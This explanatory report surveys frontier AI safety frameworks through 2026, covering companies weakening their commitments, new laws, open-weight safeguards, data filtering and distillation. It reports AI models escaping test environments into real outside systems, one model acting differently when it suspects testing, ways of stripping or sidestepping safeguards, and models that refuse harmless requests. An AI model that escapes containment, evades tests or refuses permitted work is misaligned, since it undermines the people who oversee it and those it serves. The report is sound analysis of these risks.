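Eight signatories published no framework for severe risks, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Three of them, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, are Chinese. The others include the French company Mistral, the American company Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which makes the Falcon models. IBM summarised its existing rules, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

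Three of the 20 signatories had frameworks before the Seoul summit. Nine of the other 17 later published one, so about half of them kept the pledge. That is a fair result for a promise with no penalty, although companies willing to sign were probably more likely than most to write a framework anyway. Publication dates cluster around the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline also mattered.

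### What the later companies copied and left out

All twelve companies describe how they will limit misuse of a released model, who is accountable and how they will update the framework. The three leaders' frameworks also contain the other six elements on METR's list. Of the nine later companies, however, eight promise to protect their model weights from theft, six set thresholds for dangerous abilities and only five say when they would stop developing a model.

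The later companies most often left out full elicitation, which only four of them include. Full elicitation means trying hard to bring out everything a model can do, for example by giving it tools or removing its training to refuse. A tester who does this badly may conclude that a dangerous model is safe. Elicitation probably depends more on tacit knowledge than any other element does. A promise to stop development, for example, takes no skill to write, though it could be very expensive to keep. METR's list records only whether an element appears, so even a company with all nine may have weak versions of some.

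The companies also differ in which dangers they cover. All three leaders included AI that speeds up AI research. At first, G42 covered only cyberattacks and biological threats, and Meta covered only those and chemical threats. Cohere concentrated on malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination and insecure code. It excluded models that copy themselves because it considered research on the subject too immature. A company well behind the leaders has good reason to worry most about harm its models can do now, but without thresholds it may not notice when they start to pose other dangers.

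NAVER, a South Korean internet company, provides the clearest sign of direct copying. In May 2024 Google DeepMind said it aimed to evaluate its models after every three months of further training and every sixfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in method. A month later, NAVER set a goal of evaluating its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance increased sixfold. NAVER used the same numbers for different quantities, and it is unclear what a sixfold increase in performance would be. The difference may just be loose wording in the English summary that Zhu used. In July 2026 NAVER replaced the performance trigger with separate criteria for a system's context, use and impact.

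### Practices nobody adopts and practices nobody has invented

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve texts on 65 criteria drawn mainly from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. The researchers chose a demanding standard, so low scores partly reflect how new the field is. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which is a reason for caution about G42's third place.

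The researchers then calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copied the best answer to every criterion. Suppose one company scores 80 and 10 on two criteria, and another scores 20 and 60. They average 45 and 40, but a company that copied the better answer on each would average 70. For the twelve real companies, the peer ceiling is 54 per cent, three times the median score, though it varies widely by area.

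| Area | What it covers | Peer ceiling | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Who decides, and who checks the decision | 75% | 20% |
| Treatment | The safeguards themselves | 54% | 21% |
| Identification | Which dangers the company looks for | 47% | 16% |
| Analysis | How much risk is acceptable and how to measure it | 39% | 17% |

Good governance practices exist, but each company has only a few of them. G42 has a committee of senior managers for AI risk and promises yearly outside audits. NVIDIA promises regular safety drills. Anthropic has an executive responsible for carrying out its policy, and OpenAI's board can reverse a decision by management. Banks and nuclear operators have had similar arrangements for decades, so the researchers describe the gap as an adoption problem. The obstacle is probably that managers would lose some authority, as they do with any new safety department.

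Even the best answers on risk analysis are poor. The researchers tentatively interpret this as an innovation problem, because the methods may not exist yet. No company scored 25 per cent or more for stating, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk it would accept.

However, a low ceiling could also mean that companies know how to set a numerical target and prefer not to. American nuclear regulators use a target of less than one damaged reactor core in 10,000 years of operation. An AI company could already publish a similar number, but nobody could yet calculate whether its models met it. The lack of a way to measure the risk therefore explains part of the low ceiling, and companies' reluctance to commit themselves may explain the rest.

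Companies outside the leading five had the best answer on 16 of the 65 criteria. This looks encouraging for late adopters, though the researchers point out that a company with weaker models may find it easy to make ambitious promises because it seldom has to act on them.

A score for a framework's text is also weak evidence of the company's conduct. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without the model card (a report on a model's tests and limits) that it had committed to publishing. Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded thresholds in xAI's February draft framework, and the final framework in August no longer contained those thresholds. By contrast, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened their safeguards in 2025 when their own tests could not rule out that new models might help someone make a biological weapon. This is good evidence that the three leaders had begun to act on their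 frameworks.

### The leaders loosen their promises

The same leaders were also rewriting their commitments. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. When a company changed an existing commitment, it weakened, removed or relocated it in 75 per cent of cases. This figure excludes 173 entirely new commitments. If they count as changes, a little under half of all changes were weakenings.

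Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would learn what had changed. For 64 per cent of changes, the account did not identify both the change and its direction. For 30 per cent, it did not even mention the general kind of commitment involved. The first figure was higher for changes that weakened a commitment (70 per cent) than for those that strengthened one (52 per cent).

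One of Google DeepMind's thresholds referred to AI progress speeding up substantially ("e.g. 2x") from its 2020–2024 rate. In September 2025 the company replaced this with "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. By April 2025 only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation remained, and OpenAI's twelve-item list of changes did not mention this change.

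These percentages are less precise than they look. Language models did much of the coding, and no human checked it independently of Zhu, who designed the scheme. The coders often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. Counting whole sections instead of single commitments lowers the strict figure to 49 per cent. The finding that most revised commitments became weaker is more robust, because it holds whichever company one excludes.

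By Zhu's count, about 83 per cent of the revised commitments at the leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) became weaker, compared with 63 per cent at the followers (Meta, Microsoft, NAVER and xAI). The leaders had more to weaken because their original commitments were more detailed, but the difference is still the opposite of what people who worry about latecomers would expect.

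The most important retreat concerned pausing. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind. Under the February 2026 version of its framework, it will delay a dangerous model as needed only while it has a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI can relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without similar ones, provided it says so publicly, does not add to the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind can now consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors have already released. In April 2026 Meta changed its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", although the older rule had also told staff to reduce the risk.

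Anthropic published a long explanation, arguing that if only the most careful developer stops, the others will carry on and a less careful one will end up with the most capable model. But a promise to pause was useful because it would bind a company when rivals were close. On the scale of adoption, these companies had announced the practice, then withdrew or qualified the announcement before most of them had to act on it.

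The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, criticises all four companies for this. Seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Two Chinese companies received a D−, while xAI, Mistral and a third Chinese company failed. None of the nine had run trials to measure whether people could do more harm with the models under review than without them.

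Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the graders share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their weights and leave safety controls to the customer. Four companies, including xAI and Mistral, did not answer the institute's survey, so they may have missed out on marks for practices they had not made public.

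*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's announcement of the previous edition, reported that the top performers had widened their lead. Of the five weaker companies that appear in both editions, only Meta improved its grade. According to *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, declined to guess whether the top three do well because they are American or because they are the richest and have worked on safety longest. Nationality probably isn't the full explanation, since xAI is also American and received a failing grade.

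### What followers copy from a leader in retreat

A company writing its first framework now will find that the leaders' current versions include exceptions for competition. Meta's 2026 revision, for example, added 57 commitments, including new ones on loss of control, and described the company's testing in more detail, but it dropped the flat ban on releasing high-risk models. Methods of testing and documentation were still spreading between companies while the promise to stop was disappearing. Meta may have reached its new position without copying anyone, since it faces the same competitors as the leaders.

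Clauses that refer to competitors can also make a framework less binding on late adopters than on leaders. Under Meta's first framework, the "critical" threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A company six months behind will rarely have such a model, because a leader's model can usually do the same things already. If that company copied the clause, it could follow its framework and never have to stop development.

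Relative standards can also weaken safeguards at every company. Suppose four companies each promise to be no more dangerous than models already on the market, and a fifth releases a model with weak safeguards. The four can then relax their own safeguards without breaking their promises, and nothing in their frameworks requires them to tighten again if the fifth improves. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the rival slows this decline but does not prevent it.

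### California and the European Union make frameworks compulsory

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's AI Act requires companies that put the most capable general-purpose models on the European market to assess and reduce severe risks, wherever they are based. Companies can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office their framework, review it at least once a year and send in any update within five business days.

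The legal deadlines prompted companies to publish safety frameworks, as the Paris summit had. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework on 19 December 2025, and xAI published a new framework on 30 December, two days before California's SB 53 took effect. In its compliance framework, Anthropic defines severe harm much as SB 53 does, and New York and Illinois have adopted almost the same definition.

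There is less evidence that the laws made companies more open about revisions. On Zhu's strict standard, companies failed to identify 60 per cent of changes before 2026 and 67 per cent afterwards, though with only eight revisions the difference may be due to chance. SB 53 requires a justification for a material change, and the EU code requires a list of how and why the framework changed. A company can satisfy both requirements with general statements. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every changed commitment and say whether it became stronger or weaker. A marked-up copy of the old text would provide most of this information. Anthropic has published one for five of its eight revisions, but not for its largest, in February 2026.

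SB 53 may also discourage precise promises. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, and a vague promise is harder to break. Under xAI's framework of December 2025, its models had to lie less than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. In June 2026 xAI replaced this undemanding limit with a general statement that it would judge whether risks were acceptable. Zhu found no published explanation for this or any earlier revision of xAI's framework. It is unknown whether fear of a fine played any part. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to be subject to the law's main duties.

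European fines can be much larger, at up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission could not impose them on providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, two months after the AI Safety Index stopped collecting evidence, so Mistral's last place in the index is weak evidence that European regulation has failed. Mistral may also have a framework that the graders could not see, because it has signed the EU code and a company can give the AI Office a framework without publishing the whole text.

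Together, the two laws cover the leaders and most of the later companies in the table. The main duties in SB 53 do not apply to a developer with yearly revenue of $500 million or less, however capable its models are. The AI Act does not cover systems built only for military or national security purposes. Neither law has much effect on a company that sells only in its home market. The EU's ban on unsafe airlines had the same limit in Congo.

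### After the incidents of 2026

Reactor operators changed their practices mainly after accidents, and AI companies had several accidents to learn from in the summer of 2026. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had left the models connected to the internet. Meta confirmed a similar incident in August, according to CNN, and Google confirmed in September that one of its models had entered the systems of three companies, according to The Indian Express.

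On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training. On 20 September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access, and it resumed on 1 October. This second pause came seven weeks after Anthropic first disclosed an accident, so hearing about a rival's accident was evidently not enough to prevent one at OpenAI.

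The second pause also does not fully fit the pattern of retreat. OpenAI had given itself room to relax its safeguards, yet it stopped its most valuable work for eleven days while competitors continued theirs. A company may act more cautiously than its framework requires, particularly when it risks losing control of its own systems, as OpenAI did here.

OpenAI described its new measures in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026):

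- Frontier training runs have no live internet access.
- Its strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses.
- A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
- Staff must review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

The ban on live internet access should be the easiest of these to copy, because even a small company can disconnect a training run. The company may lose some training that depends on the web. A central halt system requires control over every computer the company uses. If a late adopter's strongest model is weak, testing the containment with it would give less protection.

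There is no clear public evidence yet that Meta, Google or any later adopter has taken up these measures. Anthropic reported in November that its new Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security. This improvement in the model's behaviour reduces the need for containment but does not strengthen the containment itself. The new model also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

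It may be too early to see copying. The newest document in Zhu's collection dates from 29 July 2026, the day before Anthropic's first disclosure, and companies can change how they run their computers without revising a framework. American utilities opened INPO, their joint inspection body, about nine months after Three Mile Island. AI companies have no comparable body through which they could inspect a rival's test environment and tell its chief executive about a bad connection. A company that has disclosed no incident may have contained its models well, but its models may also be too weak to get out, or it may never have checked.

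Regulators could do some of the checking. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the European Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, a company could have to tell European regulators about the model it sells but not about a more capable one it is still testing.

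## 2023 to 2026: which safeguards survive when model weights are released

OpenAI's central halt system works because the models run on computers that OpenAI controls. A developer that publishes its weights gives up this control, leaving only the safeguards built into the weights and any added by people who download the model.

### Six layers around a hosted model

A hosted model, one that stays on its developer's machines, can have six layers of protection. The developer can add two during training by leaving dangerous material out of the training data and training the model to refuse harmful requests. The other four apply while the model is in use. Filters check requests and answers, the company checks who its customers are, its staff look for patterns of misuse across conversations, and it can ban a customer or withdraw the model.

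| Layer | When someone downloads the weights | Whether a later user can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Goes with them, as a gap in the model's knowledge | Partly, and with much more effort than refusals |
| Trained refusals | Go with them | Yes |
| Input and output filters | Stay behind, unless the developer publishes a separate filter | The user decides whether to run one |
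| Account checks | Stay behind | Nothing to remove |
| Monitoring | Stays behind | Nothing to remove |
| Power to withdraw the model | Ends | Nothing to remove |

The US House Committee on Homeland Security estimated in a November 2026 report that removing the safeguards from one recent Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

The outer layers of safeguards can catch what a filter misses. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes two researchers in state-backed programmes who used Claude to redesign toxins, work that could have led to painkillers or to poisons. Anthropic's biological filter let most of it through by design, because the filter is meant to keep novices away from known weapons and cannot detect an expert's intentions. The company banned both accounts in May 2026 for evading its regional restrictions. It now thinks the only safe way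 to offer advanced biological abilities is to limit them to users it has vetted. A developer cannot impose that limit on a model whose weights anyone may download.

These layers also fail sometimes. Russian-speaking spies used Claude to rebuild their malware whenever security products detected it, and a group of extortionists used a stolen access key for about three weeks. Anthropic eventually disrupted both operations. When a model is hosted, the host has a chance to notice misuse and stop it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists tools for tracking how people use released models among the problems researchers have yet to solve.

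A licence still applies after model weights are released, though criminals can ignore it. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* calls the licence for Moonshot's Kimi K3 restrictive. But the House committee reports that newer Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which protects the developer's income more than the public.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

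Most attempts to make safeguards last have tried to suppress knowledge in a model that is already trained. They usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training, because the knowledge is still there. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried instead to keep a model from acquiring that knowledge. The team came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and Britain's AI Security Institute.

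They built a filter with two stages. The first searched each document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from about 24,000 papers on sensitive biology. It passed the more than nine in ten documents that contained fewer than two of these terms. A small trained classifier then picked which of the remaining documents to discard. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the data and others on filtered data. In the strictest version, they skipped the second stage and discarded every document that the word list had flagged, about 8 per cent of the total.

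The team measured the result with a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, whose questions are themselves fairly harmless. The test was easy to game, since always picking the longest of the four answers would score 46 per cent. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

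The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing kind of biology. When the team trained them on up to 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of it, in 10,000 steps, they resisted for more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier safeguards. Ordinary retraining on harmless text did not restore the knowledge either. This matters for late adopters because a business that adapts a downloaded model to its own work can unintentionally weaken other kinds of safeguards.

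O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone equipped to run a hundred could run thousands more for little extra money. They expect the training material to be harder to get. Experts had spent over $200,000 making the test and its collection of papers, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. Nobody has measured how much of that material an attacker would need.

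A filtered model can also still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal handling of a topic, reduced this problem, but no combination of defences held up when the model was both trained further and given documents in the prompt. The models were also small and not very capable. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50 per cent on the original test, not far above the score from always choosing the longest answer.

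Filtering training data seems to keep models from learning scientific facts, but not from learning bad behavior. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that their models sometimes became easier to prompt into toxic output. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can learn rudeness, or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, from almost any text, whereas precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents.

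Later work has made filtering look stronger. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Learning medicine then took their largest models 7,000 times as much computing power, and the effect grew with model size. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found the same trend in protein models, which biologists use to design new molecules. Leaving out viral proteins reduced larger models' skill with viruses more, and that skill was harder to restore. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with pushing the model away from medical text during its initial training. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times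 as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026) warns against treating the missing knowledge as a guarantee that a model will resist tampering. The study rescaled some of the internal numbers in the Deep Ignorance models without changing the models' answers. After the same further training, the rescaled filtered model scored 8.7 percentage points higher than the original on dangerous biology. A developer could therefore measure strong resistance in one version of its model and be wrong about an equivalent version.

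A late adopter can filter training data this way only if it trains its own model from scratch. A company that builds on someone else's weights gets a model trained on whatever data that developer left in. A company that has already trained a large model would have to pay to repeat most of the training. The method is easy to learn because O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models. They note that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their data, but none had explained exactly what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

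### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model about 400 times as large. It announced the model on 23 October 2026, offered it at first only through its own services, and promised to release the weights by 4 November, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws kept rising as Moonshot trained it. The company traced this to security material in the general training data used in the middle stage of training, and to security exercises in the last stage, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both before the public release but kept the general programming tasks. It then tested how often the model could use recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel to take control of a program within three attempts.

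A version trained with the security material succeeded on 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released version, trained without it, on 81 per cent. The previous model, Kimi K3, succeeded on 33 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The filter therefore removed 9.5 points from what would have been a 57.5-point increase, or about a sixth. An attacker who can try many flaws will hardly notice the difference, even though the filter doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 per cent.

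The filter probably had little effect, for two reasons. Moonshot started from Kimi K3, so the filter could not remove what that model had already learned. Much of hacking is also skilled programming, which the company wanted to keep and improve. A list of words can separate papers on dangerous viruses from the rest of biology far more easily than any filter can separate knowledge of how to break software from knowledge of how it works.

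Even so, Moonshot, a late adopter, applied a safeguard that no law required and published a comparison with and without it, which developers rarely do. Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) links the decision to growing fear of AI-powered cyberattacks. The evidence comes from Moonshot's own test, and Maier's account mentions no attempt to measure how quickly further training would restore what the filter removed.

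Moonshot defends the release with a relative standard, similar to those in the leaders' revised frameworks. It does not want open weights to push the limits of AI's hacking capabilities, and it says that K3.1 Pro is weaker than closed models that have been public for at least three months. Britain's AI Security Institute had measured a somewhat longer lag for earlier open models. It found that two of them matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025 (quoted in the newsletter Import AI, 2026).

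Comparisons of raw ability leave out system-level safeguards. TechInformed points out that when the British institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 in July, they switched off these safeguards on the American models used for comparison, although the public versions have them on. An attacker who uses a closed model has to get past the safeguards, while someone who downloads K3.1 Pro gets the full 81 per cent. An open model could therefore be months behind in ability and still be more useful to a criminal.

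### Whether distillation copies safety along with ability

Distillation is training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Developers openly distil their own models to make small ones that are cheap to run. They can also distil a competitor's model without its weights, by asking it many questions and saving the answers. If the student learned the teacher's safe behaviour along with its abilities, distillation would spread safety practices to late adopters who had never tried to adopt them.

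Anthropic first accused three Chinese companies of illicit distillation in February 2026. It defines the term as a secret, industrial-scale effort to copy a model's abilities without permission, usually through accounts opened with false identities or stolen cards. Lichtenberg (2026) describes the accusation as part of a long argument about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. In September, Anthropic extended the charge to seven Chinese companies.

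Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Alibaba, and more than 23 million to Moonshot. It attributes more than 12 million in two weeks of July to DeepSeek. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, displayed Claude's answers as their own and kept some of the exchanges for training. SenseTime bought saved conversations from data dealers.

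These attributions rest on Anthropic's own records, and the company has a commercial interest in them. However, three US agencies (the NSA, the FBI and CISA) made similar accusations against six Chinese developers, according to Caixin Global (2026). The agencies called distillation the core of those companies' strategy and thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it. Beijing rejected the agencies' claims, The Next Web reported.

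Anthropic states without qualification that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer" to a model distilled from it, meaning one trained on its answers. This is certainly true of filters and account checks, which are not in the answers, but less obvious for refusals and caution, which could be. In Anthropic's own research, a distilled model could become capable of dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contained little about either, because general reasoning helps across subjects.

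Several experiments support Anthropic. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), a student model trained on a medical model's answers responded unsafely to 43 of 50 harmful medical questions, compared with 33 for the teacher and 23 for the student before training. The teacher's own answers were mostly unsafe, so the student had little safety to copy, but it still ended up worse than the teacher. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) likewise found that distillation on harmless tasks made students more likely to comply with harmful requests. *DART* (2026) suggests this may happen because students pick up the explicit knowledge in the teacher's answers but miss the unspoken limits behind them.

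Other studies found that some behaviour does carry over. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), distilled models protected private information better than ordinary models did. In one test they leaked it in 5 per cent of cases, compared with 22 per cent for ordinary models. But they expressed more stereotypes and refused to answer 32 per cent of harmless moral questions, which ordinary models almost never refused. *Imprinting* (2026) found that students of a teacher that researchers had made tolerant of harm were less inclined to avoid harm than students of a normal teacher. The difference persisted when the researchers had the answers rewritten, and later safety training did not remove it. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a student can take on its teacher's traits even from text unrelated to those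 traits.

So a student model can pick up traits from its teacher, and these might include some of the teacher's caution. Developers can also copy refusals deliberately. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher that refused almost everything, even harmless requests, to train students that learned to be safe without becoming as unhelpful. The accused companies apparently wanted capabilities instead. Anthropic says they collected examples of programming, reasoning and software tool use, and solved programming problems contain few refusals. All these experiments used students far smaller than Kimi or Qwen, so the size of the effect in a leading Chinese model is unknown.

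NIST, the American standards agency, reported in July that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack a simulated network. It was also much weaker at the task than the best American models, reaching step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, against 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, may be the reason. If the original model refuses questions about hacking, the model trained on its outputs can't learn hacking from them, so the original's safeguard would leave the new model without that skill. If so, the protection was brief, since three months later Kimi's developer, Moonshot, had raised its own hacking score from 33 to 81 per cent even after filtering.

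Anthropic describes the same mechanism at Zhipu, a Chinese company known abroad as Z.ai. Zhipu's staff wanted to give their GLM-5.3 model hacking skills and first used Claude Fable, but its stronger cyber safeguards spoiled their results. They switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, whose safeguards they judged to be weaker. A frontier developer's safeguards can therefore limit what late adopters learn from its models, but late adopters can still learn from the least guarded model of similar ability.

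### The companies that download a model

A company that downloads model weights is a late adopter even if it has never trained a model, and it takes over the host's responsibilities. Many companies do this. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, cites Mozilla's finding that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open. OpenRouter is a marketplace where programmers choose among models, so it attracts people who like to compare options, and its usage data leave out large firms that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

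For the House report on businesses, investigators obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming assistant Cursor. The report concludes that American companies already use Chinese open models widely because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones. It also finds that much of this use is hard to trace, because a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into a product that another company then buys. The last company in the chain may not know which model it is running, let alone which safeguards the original developer recommended. A company in that position has not reached the first degree on the scale of adoption.

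The report is a political document. Two Republican committee chairmen led the investigation, and in their foreword they compare Chinese AI with Huawei's telephone equipment. They had made up their minds by April, when the press release that opened the inquiry, House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), stated that Airbnb's and Anysphere's choice of "Chinese Communist AI models" threatened critical infrastructure. The report's account of American companies' reasons deserves more trust than its account of Beijing's, because it draws on those companies' own records and because the finding that Chinese models are good value hardly helps the chairmen's case.

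Companies like these can rebuild most of the missing layers. Airbnb knows its customers, can watch how they use a chatbot and can switch it off. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the model-sharing site Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on factors such as a system's permissions and whether it runs in an isolated environment, and a booking assistant needs very few permissions. A business has good reason to get this right when its own data are at stake, but less reason to worry about whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

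Some hosts add few safeguards of their own. Anzen Research, which audits models, ran Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service, which had a filter in front of the model, and on Together, a company that rents out access to open models, which ran the official weights without one. A customer choosing between the two might see only a difference in price and speed. Even when hosts rebuild the guardrails, these don't restrict people who run the weights privately. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. The House committee, citing public reports, says the attacker used a freely available Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

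### What openness does for safety

Safety restrictions can also hinder the response to a break-in. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's investigators first tried commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code because of their safety restrictions, so the investigators used a Chinese open model instead. A filter that cannot distinguish attackers from victims blocks both, and victims usually have less time to find an alternative.

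Moonshot similarly argues that K3.1 Pro could help teams check old software that nobody has reviewed for years. Hanna Foerster, who studies computer security at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give special access to defensive security researchers, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. An open model may be the only one these academics can examine properly.

Releasing weights also lets outsiders check a safeguard. The October critique of data filtering was possible because O'Brien and colleagues had released their models, which let other researchers test them in ways the team had not considered. Outsiders cannot do the same with the filtering that closed developers mention in a sentence or two. Some inspections are possible without open weights, though. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot released its weights.

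Some of the most useful open releases are safety tools. Meta publishes the weights of Llama Guard, a model that labels requests and answers as safe or unsafe, and several of the distillation experiments used it as a judge. Anzen ran its audit with Inspect, the testing software from Britain's institute. A small company can install both for free, which gives it a filter and a way to test it that it could not have built itself. Someone there still has to decide what to block and respond when test results are bad.

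The case against openness is that these benefits do not require publishing the most capable models. A small filter is enough to screen requests, and a closed developer could give vetted investigators a version that refuses less. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers will not keep comparable ones away from malicious people elsewhere. He also objects to leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. His first argument is strong only for abilities that open models already have.

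Because nobody can take back released weights, the timing of a release matters more than it does for a hosted model. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, then held back its weights for two weeks in August 2026 to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. Later users can't undo a delay, and it gives defenders a head start if they can use the model in the meantime. But two weeks is a short time to repair old software, and the strengthened safeguards would protect the public only as long as the people who downloaded the model left them in place.

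## 2025 to December 2026: Chinese developers and frontier safeguards

China is currently the fullest test of whether frontier safeguards spread. Its leading companies are only months behind the American ones, they publish many of their strongest models as open weights, and their government wants people to adopt AI as quickly as possible. Z.ai's two-week delay of one model is little evidence of whether Chinese developers regularly use these safeguards.

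### Promises without thresholds

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul in May 2024 but did not publish the framework it had promised. That December, China's AI Industry Alliance issued its own AI Safety Commitments, which 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek and Zhipu. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect their data and computers, and tell the public more about what the models can and cannot do. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Chinese ones did not require companies to set risk thresholds or promise to stop if a model exceeded them, so a company could meet them in full and still release any model.

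The alliance works with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry that also tests models. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, describes results from July 2025 for 15 models by DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. CAICT rated the risk as controllable for one model, low for three and medium for nine, which leaves two that presumably did worse. Most of the reported results are anonymous, so a developer with a bad one has less to fear from its rivals and customers. INPO, the American reactor operators' inspection body, also keeps its reports confidential, but it shows the heads of the utilities how their plants rank.

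In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It sets a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" for unacceptable risk. Developers can release a model below the yellow line as usual. Between the lines they should strengthen its safeguards and control who can use it, and beyond the red line they should suspend development or release. The laboratory tested recent models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. Some models crossed yellow lines, but none crossed a red one.

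This is the same if-then structure that Western companies use. But Anthropic and OpenAI had written rules for themselves, whereas the Shanghai framework was a template that no company had to adopt. Still, a Chinese developer without a policy could no longer easily blame a lack of knowledge.

### 857 releases, 31 results

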